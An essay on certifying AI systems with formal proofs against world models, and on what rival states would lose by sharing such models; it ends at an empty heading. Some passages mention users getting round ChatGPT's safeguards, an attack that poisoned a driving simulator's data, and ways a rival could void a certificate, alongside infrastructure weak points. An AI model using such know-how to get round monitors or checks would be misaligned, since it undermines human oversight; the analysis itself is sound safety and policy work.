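# Secrecy costs of sharing a detailed world model with a geopolitical rival

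## Certifying an AI system against a model of the world

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that their actions keep the probability of some harm, such as a long blackout or the release of a pathogen, below an agreed limit. The proof would serve roughly the same purpose as the engineering case for the safety of a bridge or an aircraft. It needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and responds to the AI system's actions.

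Within one company or country, the difficulties are mostly technical, but between rival states secrecy is a further problem. A state that relies on a proof about its rival's AI system has reason to inspect the world model behind the proof, and a model detailed enough to support the proof may contain military dispositions, weak points in infrastructure and economic intelligence. The *secrecy cost* of disclosure is the loss a state can expect from what its rival learns. No state has shared such a model with a rival, so nobody has measured this cost directly. The evidence comes from theory, cryptographic prototypes, arms control and older exchanges of sensitive data between governments.

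### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. The *world model* describes the system's surroundings. The *safety specification* states formally which effects are acceptable, often as a maximum probability of a harm. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

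The definition sets a condition on each component. The specification should encode the risks that a society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's result must be quantitative, such as a proof or a sound upper bound on a probability. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and if possible it should err towards including too many possibilities. The condition on the world model causes trouble between rivals because the facts relevant to the safety of a grid or a port include some that the owner would never publish.

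Most AI developers rely on testing instead. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before release, only for users to get round its safeguards within a day. A world model also widens the range of claims that can be proved. Without one, a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a grid controller never orders a line to carry more than its rated load. Proving that the lights will stay on requires a description of the grid itself.

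An appendix to the paper gives the definition in symbols. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, often a neural network, by which the AI system chooses its actions: it takes the observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $S$ is the set of world states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. For each state and action, $m$ returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next. The specification $\psi(\pi, m)$ gives every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

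The *certificate* is the evidence that others can check. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a British research programme, takes the idea from certifying algorithms, which return an answer with enough extra information for a very simple second program to confirm it. Finding a proof may take a huge AI system that nobody trusts, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, checking it takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Neither rival then has to trust the other's AI or engineers, as long as both trust the small checker. The paper compares this to nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because each side could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military ends.

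*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof makes the deployed system safe. The first is that the verifier is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs. The verifier is itself a program, so its soundness must also be established. The paper also notes that no general procedure can decide whether a program is safe, and that some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given formal theory. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of danger.

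The more demanding assumptions are about the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the framework to AI agents that act through software tools. In that setting, the model can focus on the quantities the contract mentions and omit the agent's internal reasoning, but it must still cover every relevant change that occurs while the agent runs, including changes from outside. A narrow model is therefore possible only where something keeps the rest of the world from interfering.

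### An illustration: the power grid

In an invented example, an AI system manages a state's power grid, which has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year. When a fault occurs, the AI tries to contain it, and its chance of failing depends on what backup the grid has. If it fails, a long blackout follows. The state and its rival have agreed that the chance of a long blackout must not exceed 1% a year.

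| Backup in the grid | Chance that the AI fails to contain a fault | Yearly chance of a long blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Secret buried line | 2% | 0.2% |
| Battery store | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mobile generators | 8% | 0.8% |
| None | 20% | 2% |

The policy is the AI's rule for responding to faults, and the specification is the 1% limit. The world model contains the fault rate, the backup and the AI's chance of failing with that backup. The buried line exists, so the full model gives 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year, and the policy passes because this is well below the 1% limit.

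The rival knows the fault rate and the four possibilities, but not which of them is true.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

If the rival used ordinary probabilities, the verdict would depend on how likely it assumed each possibility to be, and it has no grounds for those assumptions. If it gave the four possibilities equal weight, the yearly chance of a long blackout would be 0.875%, and the policy would pass. If it put a 50% chance on there being no backup and split the rest equally among the other three, the yearly chance would be 1.25%, and the policy would fail.

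*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody assigns a probability. A guarantee under this kind of uncertainty has to hold for every possibility allowed. The four kinds of backup therefore become four separate models, and the verifier uses the worst result, 2%, so the policy fails. Including mixtures of the four models doesn't change this result, since a weighted average never exceeds its largest entry.

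The same model can contain both kinds of uncertainty. The fault rate is an ordinary probability, which the rival could estimate from records of past faults, while the backup is a Knightian unknown. This is why the function $m$ returns a set of distributions instead of just one. Kolly and Segerie give an example from finance in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). The Black-Scholes model describes how prices normally move, but a careful analysis must also include the possibility of a crash, even though nobody can assign it a probability. They add that the method does not account for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

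Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and open to inspection, so they propose that the world model allow a class of behaviours for each person and that the verifier check the policy against all of them.

A safe policy can fail certification against a set of models. The grid policy does, even though its actual risk is 0.2%. Adding possibilities to the set makes a pass a stronger guarantee, but fewer policies pass. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A proof at that level would reveal nothing about the actual world, so it would be ideal for secrecy. No such proof exists for the grid, because some possible worlds have no backup.

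A model can also be wrong, which weakens any guarantee based on it. The paper estimates that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that meets its specification in the model over $n$ steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one chance in a thousand of an error each day, the bound for a year is only about 69%. The paper recommends monitoring for signs that the world has departed from the model while the AI system runs, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. A rival asked to accept a limit of 1% would still want to know how good the model is to begin with.

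### One model for several parties

In 2022, two years before the framework was named, its lead author, David Dalrymple, sketched how parties with different interests might build a world model together. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed separating three jobs that a single AI system might otherwise do at once: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting.

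AI services first turn scientific data into formal models, and human experts review the results much as programmers review code. A version-control system tracks changes to the model and records which stakeholders have reviewed each part, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Other AI services help each stakeholder express its wishes in the model's formal language. A training process then searches for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes, while a verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong.

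The next step is bargaining. A program calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. The stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide, perhaps by weighted majority, whether to deploy it. The deployed policy works at a high level and hands detailed tasks to narrower policies that run for short periods.

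Almost every step gives the parties a reason to share one model. They can state a wish such as "no long blackouts" formally only once the model defines a blackout, and they need to revise it when the model changes. The bargaining program also computes each side's gains inside the model, so a state that could not see the model could hardly tell whether the bargain was fair. Kolly and Segerie, who worked from discussions with Dalrymple, expect humans to verify the model line by line.

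The architecture does not require the parties to agree about the world. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, Dalrymple says that the process would take in "differing world-models from multiple stakeholders". Pooling these models would still reveal each side's picture of the world to the other. Dalrymple also thinks decision-makers would find it easier to join a coalition than to race if they could see how the result would be governed and expected it to be better for everyone than the status quo. This argument depends on their believing that even the winner of a race would run a real risk of catastrophe. His roadmap at the time ended with an international consortium by 2029.

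Kolly and Segerie had several doubts about the method. It would be slow and expensive, with many parts that all have to work, and somebody would have to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, companies, religions or generations, and how much weight each gets. They don't mention secrecy, probably because they pictured the model as a digest of science drawn from some two million research papers, which are already public. But a certificate for a particular grid needs more than published science. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because the answers also depend on initial conditions, which have to come from data and observation. The buried line is one of these initial conditions, and only one of the rivals knows about it.

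### From a cooperative equilibrium to cybersecurity

Dalrymple took the architecture to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, where he became director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. His *A list of core AI safety problems* treats the architecture and Safeguarded AI as one project. It proposes a modest specification, which should rule out catastrophe and perhaps add a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, without trying to capture everything that people value. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the original post saying that the programme's thesis had made it largely outdated.

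That thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. Its proposed early demonstrations included balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple hoped that success would open the way to a "cooperative Nash equilibrium", in which all players follow the safe route and none gains by being the only one to leave it. He does not say whether the "players" are states or companies.

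The hope that rivals will cooperate rests on a game-theoretic model in which two players each choose between AI with quantitative safety guarantees and mainstream AI. The best choice depends on how many years of research the safe route takes and what share of the profits of unconstrained AI it yields in the meantime. At 30 years and 3%, Dalrymple's reading of opinion in 2024, the game is a deadlock and neither player wants to cooperate. At 13 years and 6%, where he thought a successful programme could move opinion, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate too. Between these two points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperation but each is tempted to defect.

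In the model, Dalrymple assumes that a player who loses the race to a safe design keeps at least 99% of what winning with that design would have brought, because a safe design would serve all sides. The payoffs don't include what a player gives away by opening its world model to the other. That may be a fair simplification for two friendly companies, but for two hostile states it omits a loss that, if large enough, could lead a player to race after all.

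In the thesis, Dalrymple nonetheless wanted the programme's software tools to be open source, partly so that, in the long run, different actors could use them as a platform to verify certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that everyone was complying with international norms. The plans for collaboration during the programme were more cautious, and were aimed particularly at countries exempt from ATAS, the scheme under which Britain vets foreign researchers in sensitive fields.

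ARIA soon changed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems for the work because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive by default. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available. The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million.

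Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and she redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. This is one agency's judgement about politics and timing. It doesn't change the technical case for certificates, and Ammann still lists energy-system dispatch as a possible application. But it makes the 2024 thesis much less credible as a forecast of how states would behave.

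Version 2.0 also lists the privacy of certificates as unfinished work. Ammann argues that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it. People who did not carry out the verification, such as a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case or a team building on another team's verified component, need good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question. Where privacy is paramount, the certificate must also be independently checkable without exposing sensitive information to third parties. She says that existing techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, need further work to adapt them to the scale of the problem. Unlike the parties in her examples, who can usually go to court if a certificate turns out to rest on a false model, rival states mostly have no such recourse, so each has more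 reason to want to see the model beforehand.

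## Why certification seems to require disclosure

A state may want to see its rival's world model without strictly needing to. The claim that rivals cannot certify AI systems to each other without giving up secrets rests on four premises:

1. A certificate is only as good as the world model behind it.
2. For a policy with large consequences, the model must describe sensitive systems in revealing detail.
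3. A rival will rely on the certificate only if it has grounds to trust the model.
4. The rival can get those grounds only by reading the model.

If all four premises hold, a state can get its rival to rely on a certificate only by revealing secrets to the rival. Anyone who hopes to disclose less therefore has to reject at least one of the premises.

### A true model or a detailed one

The case for premise 1 is that a proof is about symbols, and the world may differ from them. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical essay from 2024, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to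 software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%. A proof about the landing would have needed a model of the atmosphere and the hardware, and any mistake in that model would have carried over into the proof.

The essay concludes that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs. This weakens the forecast but not the argument for premise 1, because a better prover doesn't make the world model more accurate.

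Premise 1 is therefore sound, but it requires less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues accept models that are much simpler than the world, as long as they err on the side of caution. One way to build such a model is *sound abstraction*, in which the modeller merges many detailed states into one abstract state and makes sure the abstract model allows everything the detailed system could do. Whatever a verifier proves about the abstract model then also holds for the detailed one.

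In the invented grid example, the owner could replace its whole account of the backup with a single claim that the AI fails to contain a fault at most 10% of the time. With a 10% yearly chance of a fault, the yearly chance of a long blackout is at most 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the policy just meets the 1% limit. The claim is true, since the real failure rate is 2%. It rules out a grid with no backup, but doesn't reveal whether the backup is a buried line, a battery store or a set of generators.

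The proof needs a true model, which can be quite vague. But the rival can't tell whether "at most 10%" is true. The proof doesn't need the buried line, so the owner would include it mainly as evidence for the 10%.

### Narrow controllers and decades-long policies

The world model has to cover every relevant effect, but Dalrymple and colleagues write that it need not be "complete". Which effects are relevant depends on the specification and on where the AI system operates, so the amount of sensitive material the model needs varies a great deal from one policy to another.

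Some important guarantees need hardly any disclosure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in a given place or for a limited time. Power grids and air traffic control now use internet connections in place of dedicated wires, and in his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall for those connections. A proof about such a firewall would concern its code and the messages an attacker might send, and would not need a map of the grid behind it.

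The specification affects how detailed and sensitive the world model must be, as a dispute over DNA synthesis shows. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would mean simulating an entire human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A reply to the essay objects that the proposals addressed the narrower question of whether somebody is using a machine to make something harmful. If the specification names the forbidden pathogens, a model of the machine and a list of sequences may be enough. That model is simpler and less sensitive, but the proof does not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

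The applications that Dalrymple's 2024 thesis considered for early demonstrations were also fairly narrow. They included medical devices, delivery routes, radio channels for mobile networks and the real-time dispatch of electricity. Dalrymple preferred problems that scientists already understood in principle and could measure well. Even a narrow task can require a sensitive model, though. A model for a medical device describes the device and the patient, which a government would rarely need to keep secret. Dispatching electricity is just as well defined, but the controller needs an up-to-date model of the network, including details such as new rooftop solar panels.

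Domains also affect one another. A lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity, so the thesis proposed connecting models of different domains. A grid certificate meant to hold during an epidemic would need at least some of the epidemic model as well as the grid model.

The top-level policy of the Open Agency Architecture is at the other extreme. In his 2022 post, davidad suggested that the founding coalition might let it run for "some number of decades". Its purpose would be to end the period of acute catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and a footnote mentions an initial phase in which it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". He assumed that a world model could contain enough of the critical dynamics for this and still be fully understandable to a group of humans. A programme of that size would affect the ports, grids and military balance of every large state. It's hard to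 see how a model could cover all the programme's relevant effects without describing those ports, grids and military forces.

Certification might require less disclosure if the top-level policy's world model were fairly abstract, which is possible because that policy leaves details to narrower ones. In a comment under the explainer he wrote with Segerie, Gabin Kolly guessed that Dalrymple would want a fine model of chemistry and physics but could accept a coarser one of economics and politics. Kolly called his account of Dalrymple's view "very simplified, probably wrong". According to the explainer, nobody knows how much of human civilisation the model would have to include.

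Time limits also help somewhat. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of how long the high-level policy might run, far less than davidad's decades. The shorter the period, the fewer future developments the model has to cover. But a proof about the coming week depends heavily on current conditions, and the owner has to renew it every week.

Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about consequential AI systems. But it is plausible for a national grid and very hard to deny for a policy that acts across the world for decades. Rivals would probably care most about certificates for such far-reaching policies.

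### Laws, parameters and current state

Even a model of a sensitive system contains a lot that is not secret. Its *general laws* describe how things of a certain kind behave anywhere, as physics does for current in a wire and epidemiology for the spread of an infection. Its *parameters*, such as line capacities and stock levels, fit those laws to a particular place. Its *current state* records where things are today. In symbols, the laws fix the form of the function $m_\theta(s, a)$, the parameters are the numbers $\theta$, and the current state is the starting point $s_0$. Dalrymple and colleagues use "initial conditions" to cover both $\theta$ and $s_0$.

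*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, treats errors about the state and about the dynamics as separate sources of unsafe decisions. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the data can be the most expensive part of a model to obtain.

| Layer | In the grid example | Where a rival could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| General laws | How power flows through a network; yearly blackout risk = chance of a fault × chance of failing to contain it | Textbooks |
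| Parameters | The 10% chance of a fault; the buried line and its capacity; the AI's 2% failure rate with that line | Past records for the fault rate; the owner for the rest |
| Current state | Whether the buried line is working today; how much load the grid is carrying | Mostly the owner's control room |

The laws in this example are public, and anyone can use them to work out that the AI must contain at least 90% of faults. Laws in some other fields can be secret, such as the physics of nuclear weapons. But the grid's secrets are all in its parameters and current state, and the proof needs one of these more than the other.

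Suppose that the buried line is out of service for a fraction $d$ of the year, that the grid has no other backup during that time, and that faults are equally likely on any day. The policy meets the yearly limit if

$$0.10 \times \big[(1-d) \times 0.02 + d \times 0.20\big] \le 0.01,$$

which holds when $d$ is at most 4/9, or about 162 days. The owner can therefore prove that the policy is safe over the year without including the repair schedule, as long as repairs take no more than 162 days. An attacker would find that schedule very useful.

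Dalrymple (2024) favours guarantees of this kind, which hold for a whole family of plausible starting conditions. The certificates described in the thesis typically have the form "if $A$ is true of the system at the start, the probability of $B$ later lies within a certain range". Here $A$ would be the limit on repairs. But the choice of specification matters. If the two states had agreed to keep the risk below a yearly rate of 1% on every day, the policy would fail on each day of repairs, when the rate is 2%, and a certificate would then depend on the system's current state.

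The parameters are harder to leave out. The policy fails if the model allows for a grid with no backup, so the proof has to use some fact about the backup, even if that fact is only the 10% bound. The evidence for whichever fact it uses is secret.

### Why humans have to audit the model

Premise 3, that a rival needs grounds to trust the model, follows from the way a certificate works. The small checking program confirms the proof but not the model, because the proof assumes the model. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple therefore treats the models as the "root of trust" for certification, the point from which all other trust derives, and requires teams of humans to audit them. AI systems would help to write the models, so without an audit people would be relying on one AI's description of the world to certify another. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that humans could read for the same reason.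 Ammann likewise holds in version 2.0 that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which humans need to audit carefully.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that proving an AI system safe relative to a world model has only "moved" the problem, because somebody must still convince others that the model matches reality. The speaker would prefer to spend the time analysing specific threats. The objection is stronger between rivals, who already distrust each other.

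An auditor also can't compare a new model with a correct one, because realistic applications have no such reference model, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out. A program can check that a model's probabilities add up to one, but it can't determine from the model alone whether a buried line exists.

The 2024 thesis does not specify which country's people should do the auditing. Inside one country, a regulator could study the model in confidence. A rival would give little weight to an audit by the owner's experts, and the owner wants to keep the rival's experts away from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will help parties who barely trust each other, because everyone can audit the specification. The specification is easy to share, since a 1% limit on blackouts reveals nothing about the grid. But they also praise industries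 in which developers must state every assumption behind a safety claim so that regulators and the public can challenge it, and here those assumptions include the buried line.

A rival might accept a certificate on weaker grounds if it had little to lose. It might also reason that a state has little cause to deceive itself about its own blackouts, because it suffers most from them. But the state could still use one model at home and show another abroad. The reasoning also does not apply to harms that would fall mainly on the rival, such as a cyberattack.

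### Whether formal models should be public

The debate about publishing the models began when a reader of Kolly and Segerie's explainer asked whether outsiders could use openly developed models to train more capable AI agents of their own. Kolly replied that the formal models "don't need to be open and public, and probably shouldn't be". He conceded that protecting them from theft or publication makes it harder to coordinate internationally and bring in many researchers. He thought open source might be acceptable if no other group could afford to train an agent in the simulation.

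Kolly was thinking of outsiders. If both rivals belong to the consortium that builds the model, withholding it from the public doesn't protect one member's secrets from the other.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis instead proposed that the modelling tools be open, that the machine-learning work take place in a secure environment under strict non-disclosure agreements, and that the models for particular applications could remain the property of the teams that made them. The thesis did not explain how an outsider checking a certificate would come to trust the private model it was based on.

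*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends a much more open arrangement, in which American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban very dangerous lines of AI research. All the evidence behind a ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. But this evidence concerns methods of training AI, so publishing it would not require either government to reveal the layout of its grid.

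The case for openness is strongest for general laws, which are mostly published already and benefit from many reviewers. Kolly's worry still applies to them, since a good simulator of chemistry could help outsiders train their own agents. Publishing parameters and current state would give the rival, and everyone else, everything the owner wants to hide.

### Which premise each scheme rejects

Premise 4 would not hold if the owner could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about a model that the rival never reads. It also would not hold if the rival could rely on a trusted intermediary to read the model. Premise 3 no longer applies if each state checks the policy in its own private model, since neither has to trust the other's. Using coarser data challenges the part of premise 2 that requires revealing detail. Excluding whole domains, such as military forces, means rejecting premise 2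 more directly, on the grounds that the model doesn't have to describe those systems at all.

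## What a detailed world model would expose

A detailed world model would contain both textbook facts and facts a rival would pay spies to obtain. How much a state loses when a rival learns a fact depends on how useful the fact is to the rival, how likely the rival is to know it already, how long it stays valid, and whether the state can repair any weakness it reveals.

### Putting a figure on the loss

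For a single fact, let $u$ be the loss per month that the owner expects while the rival can act on it, and $k$ the chance that the rival knew it already. Let $T$ be the number of months for which the fact stays valid, and $R$ the number of months the owner needs to repair the weakness. A rough estimate is then

$$\text{secrecy cost} = (1-k) \times u \times \min(T, R).$$

The exposure ends when the fact goes out of date or the owner finishes the repair, whichever comes first. The price of the repair comes on top. With invented figures for the power grid from the earlier example:

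| Fact | Loss per month | Chance that the rival did not know | Months of exposure | Secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fault rate, from public records | $5 million | 0% | Any number | $0 |
| Next month's repair dates for the buried line | $40 million | 95% | 1 | $38 million |
| Route of the buried line | $10 million | 80% | 24 | $192 million |

The 24 months in the last row are the time the owner needs to build a second line. If the owner could not build one, and the first line stayed in use for another 30 years, the cost of revealing the route would rise to $2.88 billion. Revealing the repair dates once would cost less, but a certificate that depended on them would need new dates every month, which would cost $456 million a year.

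Real figures would be much less certain. The loss $u$ includes the chance that the rival attacks at all, which depends on politics. The losses from disclosing separate facts also don't add up. The route and the repair dates are more useful together, because an attacker who has both knows when the grid has no backup and which line to keep out of service. A few disclosures may benefit the owner, since revealing strength can deter an attack.

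### What public data gives away

*Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman et al., 2004), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined the first two factors for geographical data that US federal agencies had published. After the September 2001 attacks, officials had to decide quickly and with little guidance which maps and databases to withdraw. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wanted to know how much an attacker could learn from them.

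The team first imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, estimated the damage, and noted what information each attack required. It then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices, programmes and initiatives, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geographical data. It picked the 629 of their datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive.

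Fewer than 6% of the 629 federal datasets seemed useful to an attacker, and none was essential. The team also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities, to see whether the same information was available elsewhere. At most six of the federal datasets (fewer than 1%) were both useful and hard to replace, and agencies had already removed those from public view.

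RAND found that information for choosing a target was abundant, but information for planning an attack, such as a site's internal layout and security routines, was scarce. The report made an exception for weaknesses that are neither obvious nor widely known, such as a choke point in a major power grid or telecommunications network.

These low percentages are weak evidence that sharing a detailed world model would be safe. The study left out classified data and any new information that someone might create by combining sources, and a detailed world model would contain a good deal of both. The study also focused mostly on terrorists, who can switch to another target when they lack information. A state that wants to disable a particular port has less choice, so a missing detail is worth more to it.

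The percentages also describe what was online more than twenty years ago, and combining sources has since become easier. Zhang, Wald and colleagues warn in the Stanford policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) that an AI system trained on images and sensor readings may infer sensitive locations that nobody labelled. The likely attackers have also changed. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), US agencies warn that state-sponsored groups are positioning themselves inside critical-infrastructure networks for future attacks. Such a group probably knows more about its target than any reader of public maps, and it is better placed to use any missing details it obtains.

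### Military dispositions

The secrecy cost of military information varies greatly between the kinds of fact a model might contain.

| Kind of fact | What a rival could do with it | What the rival probably knows | How long it stays valid | How the owner could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Strike forces or avoid them | Fixed bases, but few mobile units | Years for bases, hours or days for mobile units | Move the units |
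| Readiness | Attack when few units can respond | Part of it, from watching exercises | Weeks or months | Train crews and buy spare parts |
| Logistics | Cut off fuel and ammunition | Roads and ports, but not stocks or plans | Often years | Build more depots and routes |
| Sensor coverage | Approach unseen | Part of it, because radars emit signals | Often years | Install new sensors |

A submarine's position last month is of little use to a rival today. Revealing a gap in radar coverage is more harmful because the information is very useful, hard to discover from outside, and likely to stay accurate until the owner buys new equipment.

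A working model also predicts the effects of actions, so it gives the rival more than a list of facts. An owner might use it to check whether an AI system's delivery plan would leave any base short of fuel, while a rival could use it to find the depot whose loss would ground the most aircraft. Zhang and colleagues expect countries with little combat experience to be able to test military plans in their own simulations, but a plan tested on the opponent's audited model would be considerably more reliable.

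### The components that matter most

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In its final report (2004), the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the blackout to Ohio, where three high-voltage lines had sagged into overgrown trees within about 40 minutes. Their load moved to other lines, including the Sammis-Star line. When that line switched off automatically shortly after four o'clock, the failures spread across the north-east within minutes.

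Very few of the region's lines had that effect, and they did only because of the load on the network that afternoon. An attacker could not have identified them from a map, but might have with a good model of the network and its current state. Publishing the cause did little harm, though, because the remedy was to trim the trees and train the operators better.

Other weaknesses take longer to repair. Replacing the large transformers in an electrical substation can take a year or more. In *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack* (Wall Street Journal, 2014), Rebecca Smith reported that the federal energy regulator's modelling had found that losing just nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. Substations are large and stand in the open, so a list of all 55,000 would be of little use to a rival. The list of nine came from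 the model, and Smith did not print it.

Cyberattacks depend on the same kind of knowledge. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the hard part of attacking an industrial control system is understanding it well enough to cause a specific physical effect, rather than gaining access. Developing that understanding has sometimes taken a state years. Tran expects AI models trained on industrial data to shorten the work, although attackers would still have to study the particular target. An accurate model of a rival's actual grid would spare them much of that study, and it may be the main thing missing for a state that has already broken into the network.

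### Economic intelligence

A world model for an AI system that manages fuel, food or medicines has to include how much of each is in stock. If it shows that a country's fuel reserve would last 90 days, a rival learns roughly how long an embargo must continue. That figure changes slowly because adding to the reserve takes time and money. A supply bottleneck, such as the only factory that makes a valve every refinery needs, is usually harder to discover than a reserve's size and can take years to remove.

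Industrial data also has commercial value. Tran points out that computing power cannot replace operating data from a jet engine or a chemical plant, and that China's factories produce large amounts of it. Sharing a model fitted to such data reveals part of what the owner learned by running the plant. The owner cannot undo this loss once a competitor has learned how to run the process.

A government's negotiating limit is the least it would accept in a bargain. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, Japan asked for 70% of the American battleship tonnage. American codebreakers read a telegram from Tokyo allowing Japan's delegates to settle for 60%. The American side held out for that figure, and Japan accepted it. Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office, described this in *The American Black Chamber* (1931).

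A model of a power grid would contain nothing like that telegram. But a policy meant to act across the world for decades would need some account of how governments respond to offers, sanctions and threats. If each state supplied the account of its own behaviour, an honest account would reveal roughly where that state would give way. A secret negotiating limit loses much of its value once the two sides sign an agreement, but the interests behind it usually last longer, and a government can't easily change them.

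### Intelligence sources and methods

A state's world model also describes its rival, and the rival can compare that description with the truth. Suppose the model correctly gives the capacity of the backup generators at one of the rival's command posts, a figure that appears in only one internal report. The rival now knows that somebody has read the report or listened to the people who wrote it.

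In August 2019, President Trump posted a sharp photograph of an Iranian launch site after a failed launch. Amateur satellite trackers used the shadows and the viewing angle to work out which American spy satellite had taken it. The picture's sharpness also gave a good idea of how much detail the satellite's camera could capture. Iran already knew what its launch site looked like, so nearly everything it could learn from the photograph was about the satellite.

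A formal model would be even more informative, because the range of possibilities it allows for each unknown shows how unsure its owner is. If the range is narrow for one air base and wide for another, the rival learns which base the owner can observe well. The rival can then hide its activities at the first base and move its secrets to the second.

When a shared model exposes an intelligence source or method, the rival repairs the weakness that made it possible. The model's owner loses everything the source would have provided in later years, and may not notice if the rival starts feeding the source false information. This makes sources and methods unusually damaging to reveal, even when the rival already knows the facts they produced.

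### Learned simulators

The two policy papers from 2026, one by Tran and one by Zhang and colleagues, mostly use "world model" to mean a learned simulator rather than the kind of model that a certificate needs. A learned simulator is an AI system that learns from video or sensor recordings how its surroundings respond to actions. One example is Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can explore. Its knowledge is in the weights of a neural network, where humans can't audit it statement by statement.

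Learned simulators would be a poor basis for certificates between rivals. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate way to judge one for safety-critical use. Tran adds that one family of these simulators, which predicts in an abstract mathematical form instead of images, has no built-in means of inspection. Learned simulators would also make secrets harder to protect. An owner can check a formal model line by line for what each statement reveals, but may not know what a rival could extract from a learned simulator.

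Both papers mostly cover what a state could do with its own simulator, such as designing weapons with fewer physical tests or flying drones without satellite navigation. They contain little about what the state would lose by showing its simulator to a rival. According to Tran, nobody has yet published a comprehensive assessment of the national-security implications.

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to target an AI system's picture of its surroundings, a warning that does apply to formal models. Tran describes a February 2026 experiment in which researchers altered the data that a driving simulator relied on. This let them add or remove vehicles in its videos, which still looked normal. Evaluators judged the targeted attack successful in up to 55% of cases.

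A rival that has read a formal model knows every assumption behind the certificate and can look for one to break, so it doesn't need to tamper with the model itself. In the grid example, a saboteur who kept the buried line out of service for more than 162 days of the year would void the guarantee without touching the AI system.

### American and Chinese law on sending data abroad

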